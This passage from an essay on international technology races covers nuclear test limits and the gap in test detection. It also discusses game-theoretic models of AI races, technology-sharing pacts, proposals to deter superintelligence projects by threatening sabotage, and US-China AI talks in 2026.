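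Exempting Pakistan would have been fairer to it, but probably would not have prevented India's tests. India's leaders must have expected Pakistan to follow them, and they went ahead anyway. Other states would also have learned from an exemption that they could lawfully acquire nuclear weapons once a neighbour had. Neither country has tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, but both have kept building them, and by 2025 each had around 170 to 180 warheads.

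### Testing "on an equal basis"

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis", because of "other countries testing programs". TRT World's *Trump orders US to start testing nuclear weapons* notes that the announcement came a day after Vladimir Putin said Russia had tested a nuclear-powered underwater drone. That test was of a delivery system and involved no nuclear explosion. The United States had not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992. An Arabic-language Euronews report on the order (2025) dates the last Russian test to 1990 and the last Chinese test to 1996.

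It was not clear what an equal basis would require. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear weapons, and that some listeners thought Trump meant missiles. Tandon (2026) reports in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* that in February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said an equal basis "presumes a response to a prior standard", and that China and Russia had set that standard with secret tests of low explosive power.

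Yeaw's evidence against China was a tremor of magnitude 2.75, recorded in Kazakhstan on 22 June 2020. He said it was almost certainly an explosion, which China had probably muffled by setting it off in a large underground cavity. China called the American allegations "outright lies". The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, found no conclusive evidence of an explosion and no unusual activity in satellite images of the test site. The organisation that monitors for the test-ban treaty had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but its head said its monitors can only detect explosions equivalent to at least 500 tonnes of TNT.

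This leaves a gap between the limit, which is zero, and what the monitors can see. A state can cheat inside the gap, and its rival can just as easily allege cheating there as an excuse to test. Suppose one in a hundred suspicious tremors is a secret test. Analysts correctly flag 90% of the tests, but also flag 5% of the natural tremors. Only about 15% of the tremors they flag will then be tests. (These figures are illustrative, and other intelligence can improve the odds.)

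The governments that broke the silence on testing, or moved towards doing so, have regularly described themselves as responding.

| Date | Step | What the government said it was responding to |
|---|---|---|
| September 1961 | The Soviet Union resumes testing | French tests and Western military threats |
| May 1998 | India tests | China's nuclear weapons, and the threat from Pakistan |
| May 1998 | Pakistan tests | India's tests |
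| November 2023 | Russia withdraws its ratification of the test-ban treaty | The American failure to ratify it |
| October 2025 | Trump orders testing | Other countries' testing programmes |
| November 2025 | Putin asks officials for proposals on preparing a test | Trump's order |

Each of these claims has some basis, but the definition of a responder adopted earlier would separate them fairly well, because it requires evidence of a breach and a response within a set time. Pakistan would qualify because it acted within weeks of tests that India had announced. India would not, because China had already had nuclear weapons for 34 years. The American order came more than five years after the tremor in question, and the evidence that it was a breach is disputed.

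Responding can also hurt the state that responds. *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) reports that specialists agree that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. The United States has carried out over a thousand tests, so it has the least to learn from another. Euronews cites a congressional research report's estimate that the United States would need 24 to 36 months to prepare a test.

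The most recent American steps concern detection. In October 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reported an experiment with ordinary explosives designed to make muffled nuclear tests easier to detect. Days later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to visits to each other's nuclear sites. Such visits would do more than another seismic signal to establish whether a country has conducted a test that calls for a response.

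### Hostile states and states that are behind

Nuclear history cannot show how states would behave in a race where a careless deployment could harm everyone. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models such a race between two states. Each state's knowledge rises by chance through three levels. At the top level the technology is safe and always works, so the first state to get there wins. At either lower level, a state can wait or deploy what it has. At the second level, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, and a disaster gives each state −1. The number e is between 0 and 1 and represents the enmity between the states.

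Suppose both states are at the second level. If both wait, each has an even chance of losing, so each expects a loss of e/2. If one tries the weaker version, there is a probability r that this ends the race, in victory or disaster, and a smaller probability d that it ends in disaster. The attempt is worthwhile if

r × e/2 > d.

Under the conditions Stafford and colleagues analyse, neither state takes any risk unless this inequality holds. With r = 14% and d = 1%, values within their range, both states wait only if losing is at most about one seventh as bad as a disaster.

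The model has no penalties, but the inequality can be used to work out how large one would have to be. With enmity of 0.6, a state gains 0.042 − 0.01 = 0.032 from the attempt. A penalty for each attempt would have to exceed that, or exceed 0.037 if nobody could collect it from a state that had won, or after a disaster. The unit is the harm from a shared disaster. If the disaster is a nuclear war, 3% of that harm is probably more than any trade sanction could inflict.

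A state that is behind has only a crude version of the technology, which it barely understands. Stafford and colleagues find that it will deploy this version if enmity is high and the version has a decent chance of working. If the state catches up, it becomes more careful because it can get the same performance more safely. A close race between bitter rivals can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader. If enmity is moderate, or the crude version is nearly useless, the state that is behind waits, and the danger rises as it catches up.

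The initiator may be a desperate laggard, the hardest kind of state to deter. The leader may also deploy early to end the race before the laggard does something reckless. The leader would then be the first to break the limit, but could plausibly call this self-defence.

Making the technology safer can raise the overall chance of a disaster by making states more willing to deploy it. In one example with enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard may be willing to wait, and above 20% the leader may be too. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely. A coalition that rewarded restraint with safety research would have to be careful about what it shared and when.

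The inspections that a penalty requires can also change how much risk states take. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager use a related model and find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but take more risks when they learn they are close. Public information is safer on balance, except when a small lead makes victory very likely. Armstrong and colleagues were more pessimistic about making capabilities public, which is another reason for inspectors to report only breaches.

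### Paying with technology

States can also reward a rival for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leading state shares some of its technology and the laggard gives up its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts research, both race from then on. Under the pact, the leader is sure to reach the decisive technology first. The laggard gets useful technology without having to develop it, and both face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

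Paying a laggard not to race can fail where sharing technology with it would work. A laggard that accepts cash falls further behind every year, until it can no longer race effectively and the leader has no reason to go on paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal, or break it while it still has a chance of winning. If the leader shares technology instead, the laggard can still threaten to resume racing, and that threat makes the leader keep its word.

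When the everyday benefits of AI are in a middle range, the pact holds only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is the right size. In one worked example, it holds if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it would rather race. If it is three behind, the leader is confident of winning and would rather stop sharing. When the everyday benefits are too large compared with the risks, the pact fails whatever the gap. When they are small, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything.

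Perfect monitoring is not always necessary. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research secretly, but it sometimes loses more than it gains by doing so, especially if the decisive technology is far off or accidents are likely. In another, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares something on a fixed schedule. That pact can collapse through bad luck if the leader discovers nothing for a while and has nothing left to share.

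Stafford and Trager compare the pact to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. They note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have. One historian they cite denies that states traded one for the other. Security guarantees from allies also kept some states from building weapons. There is evidence that civilian nuclear assistance makes a weapons programme more likely, which would be a serious drawback with AI, where civilian and military uses are even harder to separate.

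A uniform penalty on racing could destroy such a pact. If the laggard were penalised for resuming research even after the leader had stopped sharing, the leader could stop sharing with less fear that the laggard would resume. A heavier penalty on the initiator would avoid this only if withholding the promised technology counted as the first breach. The treaty would have to say so, because a leader that withholds technology hasn't skipped any tests or sped up.

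### Threatening sabotage

Another proposal is for states to threaten to disable a rival's project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to see a rival's bid for superintelligence as a threat to their survival, because the winner might be able to dominate everyone else. They also expect states to sabotage such a bid if they can. They propose turning this impulse into a predictable deterrent through warnings, agreed inspections and measures that escalate in steps. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja say the activity most worth deterring is fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human oversight.

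Sabotage by rivals is in effect a penalty that they impose on the initiator alone. Like the punishers in the race simulations, a saboteur can slow the initiator without racing too. The threat also works if the initiator doesn't know who carried out the sabotage, because a project that keeps failing loses its value whoever is responsible. But if the sabotage leads to war, bystanders could be worse off than in a race.

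The critics' first objection is that the threshold is unclear. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence has often worked without exact thresholds, as with American threats to answer a devastating cyberattack, and that states can clarify their positions as they go. But vagueness is a bigger problem here than with a cyberattack, because even Anthropic was unsure when it had crossed its own threshold for automated research. David Abecassis, one of the critics, argues that the step from autonomous research to superintelligence could take days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections are for months or years.

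Abecassis also questions whether the threat would deter a determined state. A state loses little by racing if the punishment is losing a programme it would have to give up anyway by obeying. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such a state would at least have to spend heavily on protection, which would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable argument that the threat would slow a race, but in making it they concede that the penalty may be too small to prevent one.

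Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND warn that a state with poor intelligence could attack too soon and start a wider conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger comes from the race itself, and that inspections and agreed steps would reduce it. They are right that states might attack even without a doctrine that makes sabotage respectable, but such a doctrine could make sabotage more common.

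A new calculation shows when a state would strike early. Suppose a rival's project has a probability p of leading to domination, which the state counts as a loss of 100, and an attack counts as a loss of 10, including the risk of war. An attack now would succeed 90% of the time. The state could also wait a year, learn whether the project is a real threat, and attack only if it is. If an attack would still succeed 90% of the time, waiting is always better. If the rival's defences cut the success rate to 50% by then, attacking now is better whenever p is above 20%. At a p of 25%, three out of four such attacks would be against projects that would never have led to domination. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states avoid hardening their projects too much. The calculation supports this, but a state that expects an attack will be reluctant to follow the advice.

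A Lowy Institute commentary applies the "suicide region" argument to states. It argues that if the first AGI gives its owner lasting supremacy, deterrence fails and each side rushes to deploy. James Fearon disputes the premise in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that AGI would neither let a state destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike nor give it a perfect defence against them. If so, the loser of the race could still retaliate and would have less reason to attack early. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so even an imaginary breakthrough could provoke an attack.

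The two sides also disagree about who the aggressor is. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this description fits the bid for domination, and that sabotage is self-defence. Without an agreed limit, each state will take the view that suits it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection, explain that a limit is hard to agree on because military and civilian AI often look the same, so inspectors would have to examine a state's economic secrets as well as its weapons. They suggest a cartel of leading states and companies that would require military systems to be recognisably different from civilian ones, for example through distinct hardware.

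### The talks between the United States and China

The two states most likely to need such a limit have started to talk about AI. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular discussions. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the discussions the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu asking whether the text defines an incident and who would answer at each end.

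Such a channel could help with the problem of blame. If one country's AI agents broke into the other's infrastructure by accident, a quick explanation might keep the victim from treating the break-in as a first strike. The explanation would be more convincing if the victim could check it. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, listed wider aims before the next summit in November, including sharing good practice in testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control.

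Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In its summary, China promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to the Straits Times (*Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

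As of December 2026, public accounts of the US-China talks mention no limit on developing or deploying advanced AI, and no penalty for either side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, and their countries' trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to the newspaper's article *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

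The United States already puts Chinese AI at a heavy disadvantage through its controls on advanced chips. On 16 November, three days before the summit, it also restricted remote access to certain chips and servers, and China threatened countermeasures. These controls apply however carefully Chinese companies behave, so they do not penalise starting a race. China would have more reason to hold back if the United States offered to relax some of them in return for verified restraint, and to restore them if China broke the agreement first. The United States would have to accept a matching penalty for breaking the agreement first, which it is unlikely to do while it believes it is ahead.
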